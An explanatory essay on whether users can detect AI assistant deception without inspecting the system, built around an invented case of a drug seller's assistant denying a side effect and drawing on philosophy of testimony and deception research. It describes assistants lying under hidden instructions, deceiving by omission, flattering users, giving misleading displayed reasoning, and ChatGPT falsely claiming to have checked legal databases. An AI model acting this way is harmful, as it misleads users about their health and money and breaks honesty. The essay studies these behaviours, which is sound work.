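# Can a user tell whether an AI assistant is deceiving them without being able to inspect it?

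## What deception by an assistant is, and what its user can see

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which a company first trains to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing and then usually trains further on people's ratings of its answers. People ask assistants about their health, money and legal troubles, often because they don't know the subject themselves, and they see little besides the answer. Whether they can tell that the assistant is deceiving them depends partly on what counts as deception by a machine and partly on how much of it is visible to them.

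A man with no medical training has felt dizzy for a week after starting a new blood pressure tablet, and he asks an assistant whether the tablets could be the cause. Within seconds, it replies in clear prose that most people tolerate the drug well, that dizziness often comes from drinking too little or standing up too fast, and that the tablets are not the cause, so he should keep taking them. In this invented example, the assistant is wrong about the tablets, and the leaflet in the box lists dizziness as an effect to report to a doctor. The wrong answer could have at least four different explanations.

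A false statement from an assistant could be an honest error, made with no aim of misleading the user. People usually call the error a hallucination when the model makes up a fact outright, but a model can also repeat an error from a source. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, imagines a model that learned from internet forums where people wrongly claim that a seahorse emoji exists. The model affirms that the emoji exists, and when the user asks for evidence, it links to one of the forum posts.

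Or the man's own wording caused it. If he had written that he was sure it wasn't the tablets, since they had done him so much good, the assistant might simply have agreed. Researchers call a language model's tendency to agree with its user's stated views sycophancy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* traces it to training on human feedback, because assuming that the user is right is an easy way to look helpful. The same paper cites work by Wei and colleagues in which models did far worse even at simple sums once the user had stated that 1 + 1 = 956446. In medicine, *When helpfulness backfires* describes the problem as a conflict between honesty and helpfulness, both of which developers want, in which models favor helpfulness.

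A third possibility is that a company selling the drug runs the assistant and has instructed it to keep customers on their tablets. The assistant then has a concealed aim, a goal that shapes its answers and that nobody discloses to the user. It can pursue this aim without saying anything false. If it leaves out the sentence saying the tablets aren't causing the dizziness and keeps the two true ones, about how well people tolerate the drug and where dizziness often comes from, the man will conclude for himself that the tablets aren't the cause.

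Finally, it could be a lie. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false or, for an AI system, one that contradicts what the system otherwise shows it takes to be true. Suppose the company had pasted the leaflet into the assistant's instructions, and the assistant still answered that the tablets were not the cause. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) worry about such cases, for example a model acting as a doctor that spreads false claims about diseases to sell more vaccines.

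An error, flattery and a lie can appear on the user's screen in exactly the same words. Huan and colleagues define the probability of hallucination as 1 − P(truth), the chance of a wrong answer to a plain question, and the probability of lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent), the chance of a wrong answer when an instruction or incentive pushes the model towards one. The definitions differ only in that instruction or incentive, which the user does not see.

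### Can a language model lie at all?

Many people would object to the word "lie" here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition. A liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner makes up a hiding place to mislead his interrogators and happens to name the right one, so he lies even though what he says is true.

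Two of the four conditions concern the speaker's mind, which makes them hard to apply to a machine. The computer scientist James Hendler argues in *Would AI Lie to You?*, published in Communications of the ACM, that an AI system cannot lie by the usual definition because it has no intentions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for someone who, unlike a liar, does not care whether what he says is true. They think this indifference describes language models better than talk of hallucination does. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, if it has any, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a part. When the drug seller's assistant denies the side effect, it may be contradicting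 something like a belief, or it may be playing a salesman.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) replies that little of this matters to the person deceived. It defines deception as regularly causing false beliefs in others as a means to some end other than truth. If models only play roles, they can still play deceptive ones. One of the paper's examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. After a ten-minute outage, CICERO explained its absence by telling a human player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues read this as a move to build trust and win. That may be right, but a model that learned from human chat could also produce the excuse because players write such things, whether or not it helped in the game.

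The same doubt applies to any definition based only on behaviour. *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) uses a deliberately undemanding one, under which a system can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Thormann objects that even the seahorse answer meets this condition if we add that the model has the goal of satisfying users and that a linked source helps to satisfy them. He prefers to require internal states that work roughly as beliefs and desires do, in a sense so minimal that even a thermostat has them.

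His objection is a good one, but much of it can be answered by asking why a system produces a falsehood. From here on, deception means causing or maintaining a false belief in someone because that serves an aim of the system or of whoever directs it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why the word "because" matters. It describes a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit, but the coins don't select the denial for its effect on anyone. A better test compares two falsehoods. A trader who used the tip keeps the gains by denying it, while a trader who didn't use it gains nothing by confessing. If a model favours the false denial but not the false confession, its falsehoods depend on the advantage they bring.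 The seahorse answer would not count as deception under this test, because the model would say the emoji exists regardless of who stood to gain.

The definition doesn't require the model to be conscious or the aim to be its own. In another of Shkolnikov's comparisons, a person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener even though the strategy came from the script. Likewise, an assistant may deceive the man with the dizziness even though it is the company that wants to keep him on his tablets. Sycophancy is harder to classify. Thormann reports that Smith and colleagues exclude what they call conditioned deception, a trained or evolved reflex like that of an opossum playing dead, and a model that agrees because disagreement once earned it poor ratings may be showing only such a reflex. The line is not sharp, but flattery counts as deception here only where the false belief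 itself produces the benefit, as when the man stays a contented customer because he still thinks his tablets aren't to blame.

Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, considers the debate over the word "lie" a distraction. He argues that new users need a blunt warning, and that "it lies" works better than a lecture on confabulation. The warning is hard to fault, but as a description it merges lies with honest errors, which occur in different places. Errors occur where the model learned too little or learned something wrong, while lies occur where somebody gains from them.

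### Deceiving with true sentences

The seller's selective answer contained no false sentence, and people often deceive each other this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before.

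The philosopher Paul Grice held in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to give enough information, and to be truthful, relevant, and clear. *Deception, trust, and credibility* recounts that McCornack's information manipulation theory added in 1992 that a speaker deceives by violating any of these expectations in order to mislead. A speaker can therefore deceive by leaving something out, changing the subject, or obscuring the point with jargon and hedges, as well as by saying something false.

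*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) turns the theory into a scoring procedure for language models and tries it on scenarios that include a healthcare agent with an incentive to downplay side effects. One model splits the material behind an answer into single facts and weights each from 1 to 3 by how much the conclusion depends on it. Another model scores how the answer treats each fact on the four dimensions, from 0 for no manipulation to 1 for high manipulation. The average of a fact's four scores is its manipulation score, and the weighted average of the manipulation scores is the deception index.

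The selective drug answer can be scored by hand. It fairly reports two background facts, that most people tolerate the drug and that dizziness often comes from thirst or standing up, so each has weight 1 and scores 0. The leaflet's entry on dizziness has weight 3. The answer omits it (1 for quantity) and steers towards harmless causes (say 0.66 for relation), with 0 for quality and manner, which averages 0.415. The index is (3 × 0.415) / (1 + 1 + 3), or about 0.25, and none of it comes from a false statement.

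The procedure doesn't require inspecting the model, but it needs the full list of facts. If the list excludes the leaflet, which the man has not opened, the index falls to zero. A person can therefore detect an omission only if they have another way of knowing what is missing.

### What the user has, and what inspection would add

The man has the text of the answer. With many assistants he also has displayed reasoning, the steps that the assistant shows as its way to the answer. These are more text from the same model, and they can differ from what produced the answer: Park and colleagues describe a model that gave an elaborate case for its choice of crime suspect when measurements showed that race had driven the choice. He has his own knowledge, which is close to nothing about blood pressure drugs but rather good about when he feels dizzy. (Whether he also has the assistant's testimony,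 its word as a reason to believe something, is a separate puzzle.)

He can ask further questions, but he will learn less from the answers than he might expect. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When asked for the number later, it answers 7. But if the experimenter removes all randomness before that last question, the model is in the same state in every game, and the number it reports can still vary. So there was no particular secret number before the question. The same caution applies if the man asks why the assistant cleared the tablets, because the model composes the explanation afterward. Asking how sure it is has a similar weakness. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) collects models' ratings of how likely their answers are to be correct, but notes that these ratings do not directly establish what a model believes.

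And he can go elsewhere, to the leaflet, a pharmacist or another assistant. Few people do so as a habit. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, all of whom had already met misleading answers, and only 8.64 per cent reported that they always checked. (Much of what these users called deceptive was oversimplified or out of date, which without an aim behind it is honest error.)

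Inspection means looking at a system's instructions, logs, training or internal states, which its developer can do and its user cannot. In the drug case, the instructions would reveal the seller's order, and the log would show whether the model had been given the leaflet when it denied what the leaflet lists. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tries to detect models stating what they believe to be false, calls such a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone is enough to identify it, and introspective if identifying it takes other evidence, such as what the model learned in training. The lie about the tablets is contextual, so a researcher with the whole transcript could identify it, but the man sees only the part that appears on his screen. A developer could also ask the model his question a hundred times with the sales instruction and a hundred times without it, and see whether the false answer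 is more common with the instruction. Tools that read internal states might reveal even more, although Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no lie detector for language models*, found that two early ones failed to generalize in basic ways.

### Three questions, and some arithmetic

The man might confuse three questions: whether the answer is true, whether the assistant is deceiving him, and whether he should rely on the answer. He can check whether it is true in a minute by opening the leaflet, but that won't tell him whether the assistant deceived him. A false answer could be an error rather than a lie, and a true answer would not rule out deception, as Mary's reply shows. Whether he should rely on the answer also depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily he could catch it. He might reasonably trust the seller's assistant about a pharmacy's opening hours, but distrust an honest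 assistant that gets doses wrong one time in ten.

If he hopes to spot deception by some sign in the text, he needs to know how often the sign misleads. Say that 50 out of 1,000 answers are deceptive. That 5 per cent is the base rate, how common the thing is before anyone has looked for a sign. Suppose the sign is that the answer plays down a risk, and that it appears in 40 of the 50 deceptive answers. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases in which it appears, is 80 per cent. Suppose it is absent from 760 of the 950 harmless answers. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases in which it does not appear, is 80 per cent as well. (Clinicians often fold the two figures into one, the likelihood ratio, here 4.)

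Of the 1,000 answers, the sign appears in 40 deceptive ones and 190 harmless ones, so only about one in six answers with the sign is deceptive. If half of the 1,000 answers were deceptive and the sign appeared at the same rate in each group, four in five answers with the sign would be deceptive.

Chance level is the score expected from guessing. Experimenters often make honest and deceptive answers equally common, in which case chance level is 50 per cent and a score of 54 per cent is barely above it. With the 5 per cent base rate, someone who calls every answer honest is right 95 per cent of the time but never catches a deception.

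## What reasons a non-expert can have for believing a source they cannot check

In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The man with the dizziness has much the same problem with his assistant, because he wants to know whether to believe its answer about the tablets but can't judge the answer himself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applies Socrates' question to modern laypeople, who depend on specialists for much of what they need to know and can't become specialists before they must decide.

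The philosopher John Hardwig argued in papers of 1985 and 1991 that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agrees that laypeople lack these reasons, since they usually don't have all the premises the expert argues from, can't tell how strongly those premises support the conclusion, and have never heard most of the objections. Hardwig still allows that people can gain knowledge from an expert's word. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, explains that on this view, people who trust the right expert gain knowledge but are lucky to have trusted the right one.

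### A right to believe, or a duty to watch

Hardwig's answer is as bad as it sounds only if a hearer needs reasons before believing what someone says. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a disagreement among philosophers about whether testimony (another's word as a reason for belief) justifies beliefs in its own right or only through perception, memory and inference.

Under Tyler Burge's 1993 Acceptance Principle, a person may accept as true anything they understand that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge compares this to relying on one's eyes or memory, which people have a right to do even if they can't explain what justifies it. He thinks that when someone presents an intelligible statement as true, the hearer can presume its source is rational. In *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, Herbert (2025) reads Burge as saying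 that only reasons the hearer actually has can cancel the right to accept a statement, so the hearer has no duty to look for reasons to doubt it.

Such reasons can be powerful when a non-expert has them. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with his eyes shut, who hears a voice nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. He may well believe the voice until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

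The man with the dizziness has seen no blindfold. The assistant's answer is clear and is presented as true, so under Burge's principle he can apparently accept it. If the drug seller has told the assistant to keep him on his tablets, that would be an excellent reason for doubt, but he can't act on it because the instruction is hidden from him. He could therefore be fully entitled to believe the answer and still be deceived.

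In 1994, Elizabeth Fricker called views like Burge's "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She requires the hearer to monitor the speaker by staying alert to signs of incompetence or insincerity. The hearer needn't find any, as long as he would notice and respond to them if they were there. Goldberg's invented character Polyanna, who believes whatever anyone tells her, illustrates the worry. When an honest speaker tells her something true, she has no reason to doubt it and believes it. But she would have believed a liar just as readily, so it seems wrong to say that she knows it.

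Herbert replies that monitoring may be redundant. He concludes that most speakers tell the truth, because people who lie risk resentment, disapproval and the loss of other people's help, and many would feel guilty even if nobody found out. Someone who wants to draw mostly red marbles from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue could examine every marble first, but she would also get red nine times out of ten blindfolded. Similarly, if monitoring matters only because it makes a hearer's beliefs tend to be true, a hearer among mostly honest speakers doesn't need it. Those who think knowledge requires monitoring must find another reason for it.

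How much monitoring would add can be calculated with a formula from Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*. Let *a* be the chance that a source's statement is true, and *b* the chance that the hearer sorts it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The chance that a statement is true, given that the hearer believes it, is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

Iizuka's example combines a mediocre source with a sharp hearer. With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.9, about 93 per cent of what the hearer believes is true. But people judging whether strangers are lying score only slightly above chance, so 0.55 is a more realistic value for *b*. If *a* is 0.9, as with the jar, then out of 1,000 statements the hearer believes 495 of the 900 true ones and 45 of the 100 false ones, and almost 92 per cent of what he believes is true. If he believed everything, the figure would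 be 90 per cent, so he rejects 405 true statements to gain less than two percentage points.

So Herbert's argument is strong where the 90 per cent figure holds. But he stresses that the reliability of a way of forming beliefs depends on the environment, and an assistant's environment is different. An assistant doesn't risk losing friends by deceiving someone. The company behind it may fear a scandal, but it may also profit from the false belief. A good average can also mislead. The drug seller's assistant could be accurate about deliveries and opening hours, and have a good record overall, while 70 per cent of its statements about the side effects of the seller's own drugs were false. A hearer who believed everything it said about side effects would be right 30 per cent of the time. A hearer with *b* at 0.55 would do only slightly better, at 34 per cent, but one with *b* at 0.9 would reach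 79 per cent.

Monitoring, then, is redundant when the source is good and nearly useless when the monitor is unskilled, so it would be most useful to a skilled monitor facing a bad source. Whether anyone has that skill with AI assistants is an empirical question. Iizuka points out that AI systems may not show the same signs of falsehood as humans, and that people who unconsciously treat a program as a person may look for the wrong signs.

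### Whether an assistant's answer is testimony

Burge's principle assumes a rational source, and Fricker's account has the listener watch for signs of insincerity. Both were thinking of people. If an AI assistant's answer isn't testimony, the user may have no default right to believe it.

Iizuka compares learning from a friend that Jimmy Carter was the 39th President of the United States with learning it from ChatGPT. The two cases look alike, which suggests that the second is also testimony. But an assistant is a machine, and people learn from machines in another way, as when they read on a thermometer that it is 26 degrees. The philosopher Ernest Sosa sets two requirements for beliefs based on instruments. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and its user must have some non-arbitrary ground for assuming so, such as having seen it work repeatedly or having heard from others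 that it does. Burge doesn't require a hearer to have such a ground before believing testimony.

Many philosophers think that only someone with beliefs, intentions or responsibility for what they say can testify, which would exclude machines. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing trust in people from trust in objects. A person who breaks our trust betrays us, whereas a car that won't start only disappoints our expectations. He argues that an informant deserves the first kind of trust only if they believe what they say. In an example he takes from Jennifer Lackey, a creationist whose job is to teach evolution teaches it well. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but Pritchard thinks a pupil who later learned what she believed would feel betrayed. An AI system that doesn't understand its output doesn't believe it either, so it can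 no more be trusted to be sincere than a thermometer can.

The pupils still learn about evolution from the teacher, whatever she believes, and Lackey holds that a hearer can gain knowledge from reliable testimony even when the speaker lacks it. On such grounds, Iizuka thinks it is reasonable to treat some machines as quasi-testifiers. Billy Wheeler goes further and argues that a machine can testify if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. Iizuka doubted that ChatGPT had this ability, but an assistant that reports a side effect under one set of instructions and omits it under another would seem to have it. By Wheeler's test, the assistant would then qualify as a testifier because of the same ability that makes its testimony dangerous.

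Iizuka proposes looking at the hearer instead of the machine. People who take an answer at face value regard the assistant as a testifier, and people who interpret it first regard it as an instrument. For example, someone who reads 1:55:06 on a clock normally concludes only that it is about 1:55. Similarly, a man who knew that an assistant played down side effects could take "rarely causes dizziness" to mean that the tablets might well be to blame. This is a sensible way to use a biased source, but it only works if he knows the direction of the bias. He doesn't know that about the seller's assistant, so he needs some evidence about the source of its answers, whether he calls them testimony or instrument readings.

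### Goldman's five kinds of evidence, tried on an assistant

Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. A default right to believe what one is told doesn't help, because the novice can't believe both. He lists five kinds of evidence that might favour one expert: the arguments they exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people in a position to judge or certify experts, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The man would be in the novice's position if his pharmacist suspected the tablets and the assistant still cleared them.

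Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use directly because many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell from his own knowledge whether they are true. He may still learn something from how the experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every piece of evidence her rival brings, and the rival never rebuts hers, the best explanation may be that she knows more about the question, which would make her more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification. The novice has his own reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are better than her rival's, even though he doesn't share her reasons for her conclusion. Goldman also gives some weight to quick and smooth replies, but he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

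An assistant's quick, smooth replies are almost no evidence of expertise, because it can produce them on almost any subject. The man could put the pharmacist's objections to the assistant and see whether it can answer them. If it gives way, that may only be sycophancy, which he could test by making up a silly objection and seeing whether it gives way to that too. If the assistant wins, Goldman's inference goes from its better performance to greater expertise, and from greater expertise to a true conclusion. The second step assumes that experts say what their expertise leads them to believe, but a deceptive assistant with the whole leaflet in its instructions might beat an honest pharmacist who had forgotten half of it.

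Next, he could ask other assistants. Goldman shows with a little probability theory when a second opinion adds anything. Let H be a hypothesis, here that the tablets are not the cause, and let X and Y stand for two sources' each asserting it. The likelihood ratio for both assertions together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The first fraction measures how strongly X's assertion alone supports H. The second compares how likely Y is to assert H when H is true with how likely Y is to assert it when H is false, given that X has already asserted it. If X is a guru and Y is a follower who believes whatever X believes, Y asserts H with probability 1 whether or not H is true, so the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether H is true.

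Suppose an assistant says the tablets are harmless in 80 per cent of cases where they are harmless and 40 per cent of cases where they are not. Its answer has a likelihood ratio of 2. When a second assistant with the same rates agrees, the ratio rises to 4 if its errors are independent of the first's, but could stay at 2 if it learned from much the same text and repeats the first's mistakes. The man can collect as many agreeing answers as he likes, but he can't easily find out how independent they are. He has more reason to assume independence when the concern is deception, because a rival company's assistant is unlikely to have received the drug seller's instructions, though it may well have picked up the same errors from the internet.

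Most people get appraisals in the form of credentials. For an assistant, the equivalent might be independent test results or approval by a medical regulator, which a user could find if somebody published them. But unlike a doctor's degree, which belongs to the same person who later sees the patient, a test result describes the model as it was on the day of the test, without any instructions that a drug seller adds afterwards. The man would need an appraisal of the assistant as the seller runs it, and the seller has no obvious reason to let him have one.

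Evidence about a source's interests bears most directly on deception, and Goldman considers it one of the easier kinds for a novice to get. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the novice has less reason to believe that person. Interests can also distort what sincere people conclude. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs by Friedberg and colleagues. They found that 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

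The man can see whose website he is on, and if it belongs to the drug's seller, he has a good reason to prefer the pharmacist's opinion. That reason is weaker if the pharmacist earns money from selling a different drug. But he can't see the assistant's instructions, or whether the owner of a neutral-looking health site takes money from the manufacturer. So he can often identify a possible motive to deceive him, but he can rarely rule one out.

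Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. He argues that a novice can score some past answers without the expert's knowledge, because anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts could assess when it was made. In 2001, almost nobody could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some way of knowing. Luck is a poor explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers.

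The man can keep a record of this kind for questions whose answers he eventually learns. He will find out whether the pharmacy was open on Sunday, but he is less likely to find out what caused his dizziness, which may fade for other reasons. His record would also consist mostly of questions on which nobody wanted to deceive him. A hundred correct answers about opening hours are decent evidence that the assistant gets opening hours right, but very poor evidence about how it will answer when the truth would lose the seller a customer.

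### Magnus on the usual ways of judging a claim online

Goldman's novice compares two rival experts, but people who consult an assistant often have only one answer. They are more like someone reading a claim on an unfamiliar website. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that chatbots frustrate, at least to some degree, five methods people use to judge such claims.

He doesn't think an accuracy figure would solve the problem. A rate measured for ChatGPT wouldn't apply to its competitors, or to ChatGPT itself after its developers changed it, and answers vary with the topic and the wording of the question. Knowing exactly how the system works wouldn't let the user sensibly estimate how likely an answer is to be true, either.

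The first method is to rely on authority, believing an established source and discounting a shady one. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it can't have any concern for the truth. It has only a model of which words tend to follow which, and no separate access to the world those words describe. An instruction to answer truthfully is just more words for it to respond to. One of his examples is from 2023, when a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers had asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

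Another reason is plausibility of style. A reader who knows little physics may still notice that someone writes like a physicist. This is usually some evidence of knowledge, because people who learn to talk like physicists tend to pick up some physics. Magnus draws on Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a subject, and contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work. The two tend to go together in people. But a language model learns to produce text that looks like what experts write, so it has the style whether or not the content is right. This seems the hardest of the five objections to answer, and it applies equally to honest errors and to lies.

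Plausibility of content is a slightly better guide. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea from the philosophy of science, and it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who has never heard of the thesis can see that this is wrong, because two of the names don't match. Readers can therefore reject absurd answers, but Magnus denies that they can accept an answer just because it is plausible. Someone who sincerely asserts a plausible claim gives a reason to believe it, at least if little is at stake, but someone who is only guessing doesn't. Readers can't tell which of the two a chatbot is doing from how confident or timid its wording is.

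Calibration means testing a source on what one already knows and then trusting it about the rest. This often works with people, because their knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where one's own does. ChatGPT, however, gave Magnus fairly good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, and terrible ones about a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention by name. Anyone who had tested it on inductive risk would have been wrong to trust it about the thesis. Earlier questions in a conversation can even make later answers worse. When asked about the thesis first, the chatbot said it had no information, but after questions about inductive risk it wrote several paragraphs about the thesis.

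His last method is sampling, which means believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, for much the reason Goldman's formula gives. He also asks why someone who is going to consult traditional sources as well should consult the chatbot at all. One reason is that a chatbot can tell the man in seconds that dizziness after a new tablet is something to look up in the leaflet, and finding the right question often takes most of the effort. Magnus allows that people might combine the methods, and says his survey doesn't prove that chatbots can never be trusted.

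### Can a chatbot have a concern for truth?

Magnus submitted his paper in 2023 and tested a version of ChatGPT from that year, so some of his details are out of date. Many assistants can now search the web, for example. The premise about truth matters more, because much of his argument depends on it. It is close to the view of Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who call chatbot output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense.

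Magnus considers one piece of evidence against this view. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on records of Othello games and found strong signs that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that this is a model of the game only within a model of discourse. A chatbot's advice on a move would reflect Shakespeare's play and the history of the game as well as the position of the pieces. That may explain why the chatbot would play badly, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has no representation of the board. If it has one, its answers can agree with or contradict that representation.

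Later researchers, such as Huan and colleagues in their work on lying, look for such contradictions. Suppose a model correctly lists dizziness as a side effect of a drug, then denies it after somebody tells it to protect sales. The model still has the information. To deny such facts reliably, for this drug and a hundred others, it needs a way to identify which answers to avoid. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't need this, because he doesn't care which answers are true.

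It is less certain whether this pattern reflects belief, since the model may only be role-playing. Even so, Magnus's premise is too strong if it means that nothing in a chatbot distinguishes true statements from false ones. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a model can represent a fact without any steady tendency to state it.

The weaker version is worse for the user. A chatbot that doesn't track the truth will sometimes say absurd things that the reader can catch, but one that represents the fact and states its opposite can choose a falsehood that fits everything the reader knows. The one use of plausibility that Magnus does not reject therefore works best on honest errors. Calibration is also less reliable, since a deceptive assistant could answer every question correctly except the one on which somebody gains from a lie.

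### The objection that only experts can use the evidence

Levy, writing in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence separate better experts from worse ones, but objects that novices can't apply them when they need to. Novices need to know the subject to judge whether a rebuttal is good or merely slick. They also need to know it to judge whether experts agree independently, because scientists properly rely on each other's work, and how much reliance is proper differs from field to field. Credentials don't solve the problem, because both sides have them in long-running disputes. For example, Frederick Seitz, whom Levy names among the allies of those who sowed doubt about established science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

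Track records can be just as hard to assess. Levy gives the example of the 2008 recession, to which some researchers have attributed at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, while others find that deaths from all causes tend to fall during a recession. If specialists can't agree on what happened, a novice can hardly judge whether their predictions were right.

Levy compares the novice to an expert who judges a field outside her own, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Her judgment is unreliable despite her expertise elsewhere, so the novice's can hardly be better. Levy thinks people use evidence such as credentials only to extend trust they already have, for example from a university they respect to its graduates, or from a newspaper to the professor it quotes. People who start by trusting the wrong sources will extend that trust just as carefully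 and end up worse off.

The best reply is in Goldman's discussion of track records. A person doesn't need to be a mechanic to see that a car now starts. Levy grants this but argues that when a record is that easy to read, the dispute will already have ended, so the remaining disputes are those in which records don't help. That may be true of climate change, but it is much less true of the questions people bring to assistants. For example, two well-funded camps haven't spent decades fighting over whether a particular drug can cause dizziness, and a man who asks about it would understand the drug's leaflet if he had it.

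He also probably trusts his pharmacist already, and he can extend that trust or withhold it, as Levy describes. The objection is most serious for someone who has no trustworthy source to begin from, or who has come to judge other sources against the assistant. Levy's remark about track records also applies here, in a way he may not have intended. He says he can easily tell when ChatGPT has broken down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all, but an assistant that deceived its users would appear to be working.

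Levy proposes improving the conditions in which novices judge sources, rather than the novices' own abilities. When trade grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, societies developed trade associations and other institutions that made it safer to deal with strangers. He wants something similar for information, so that the signs people already use to judge sources are more closely tied to reliability. For AI assistants, this would shift part of the work of judging reliability from the user to whoever can inspect the system.

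### Reliable, but too easily wrong

Even excellent evidence that an assistant is usually right might not give a user enough reason to trust it. Pritchard accepts that generative AI is reliable, meaning that its answers are very likely to be accurate, but argues that it is untrustworthy because it lacks safety. He calls an outcome safe if it couldn't easily have failed to happen. A parachute with a design flaw might open 99 per cent of the time but nearly fail to open on every jump. No sensible person would trust that parachute, even though it is reliable.

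He argues that knowledge also requires safety, meaning that the belief couldn't easily have been wrong. Someone who concludes from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right. But they don't know that it has lost, because they would have been wrong if just a few balls had fallen differently. If they read the result in a respected newspaper, they do know, because such newspapers take great care over lottery results and couldn't easily have printed the wrong one.

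Pritchard then argues that AI answers resemble the first belief. If a system invents facts, and even sources to support them, its answers aren't aimed at accuracy even when they are accurate. Small changes can also have surprising effects. A system may describe one image accurately and get another wildly wrong, even though the two look identical to a person. A true answer from such a system might therefore easily have been false, so a person who believes it only because the system gave it doesn't gain knowledge.

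The strongest reply is that safety depends on the question. The parachute comes close to failing every time, whereas Pritchard's evidence shows that generative AI sometimes fails badly. In Magnus's example, ChatGPT struggled with a thesis that a handful of papers mention, but that doesn't mean it nearly got the capital of France wrong. An answer looks safe if the assistant would give the same correct answer however someone phrased the question. Errors about obscure philosophy don't undermine that answer any more than a newspaper's mistakes about opera undermine its lottery results. The user may not know which answers are safe. On some views of knowledge he doesn't have to, but then he is in the position Hardwig describes, knowing things by trusting well without being able to say why his trust was good.

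Pritchard argues that hallucinations are not deceit because the system usually admits an error at once when users point it out, whereas a deceiver would insist it was right. The lawyer's chatbot did insist, which shows that the behaviour varies, but not that the chatbot was deceiving him. An assistant that gives way whenever a user objects may be flattering the user rather than revealing how it produced the original answer, so a quick retraction is only weak evidence that the answer wasn't deceptive.

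Pritchard's notion of safety nevertheless fits deception well, perhaps better than it fits error. Suppose two health sites look the same and their assistants write in the same style, but one assistant has no concealed aim and the other works for the drug's manufacturer. The man happens to click on the first site, and its assistant correctly tells him that his tablets can cause dizziness. But if he chose at random and would have believed either assistant, he could easily have ended up with a false belief, so by Pritchard's standard he may not know what the honest assistant told him. Pritchard advises combining an assistant's answer with independent support. If the man reads the same thing in the leaflet, his belief no longer depends on which site he clicked on.

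## How well people detect lies told by other people

Fricker's advice to monitor speakers helps only hearers who can tell insincere speakers from sincere ones, and psychologists have been measuring that ability since at least 1941. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 published and unpublished documents, in which 24,483 people judged messages from 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people watched 16 speakers in recordings of about 52 seconds each and decided whether each speaker was lying. Usually half of the messages were lies, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on average. The judges had no training or equipment, and didn't know the speakers.

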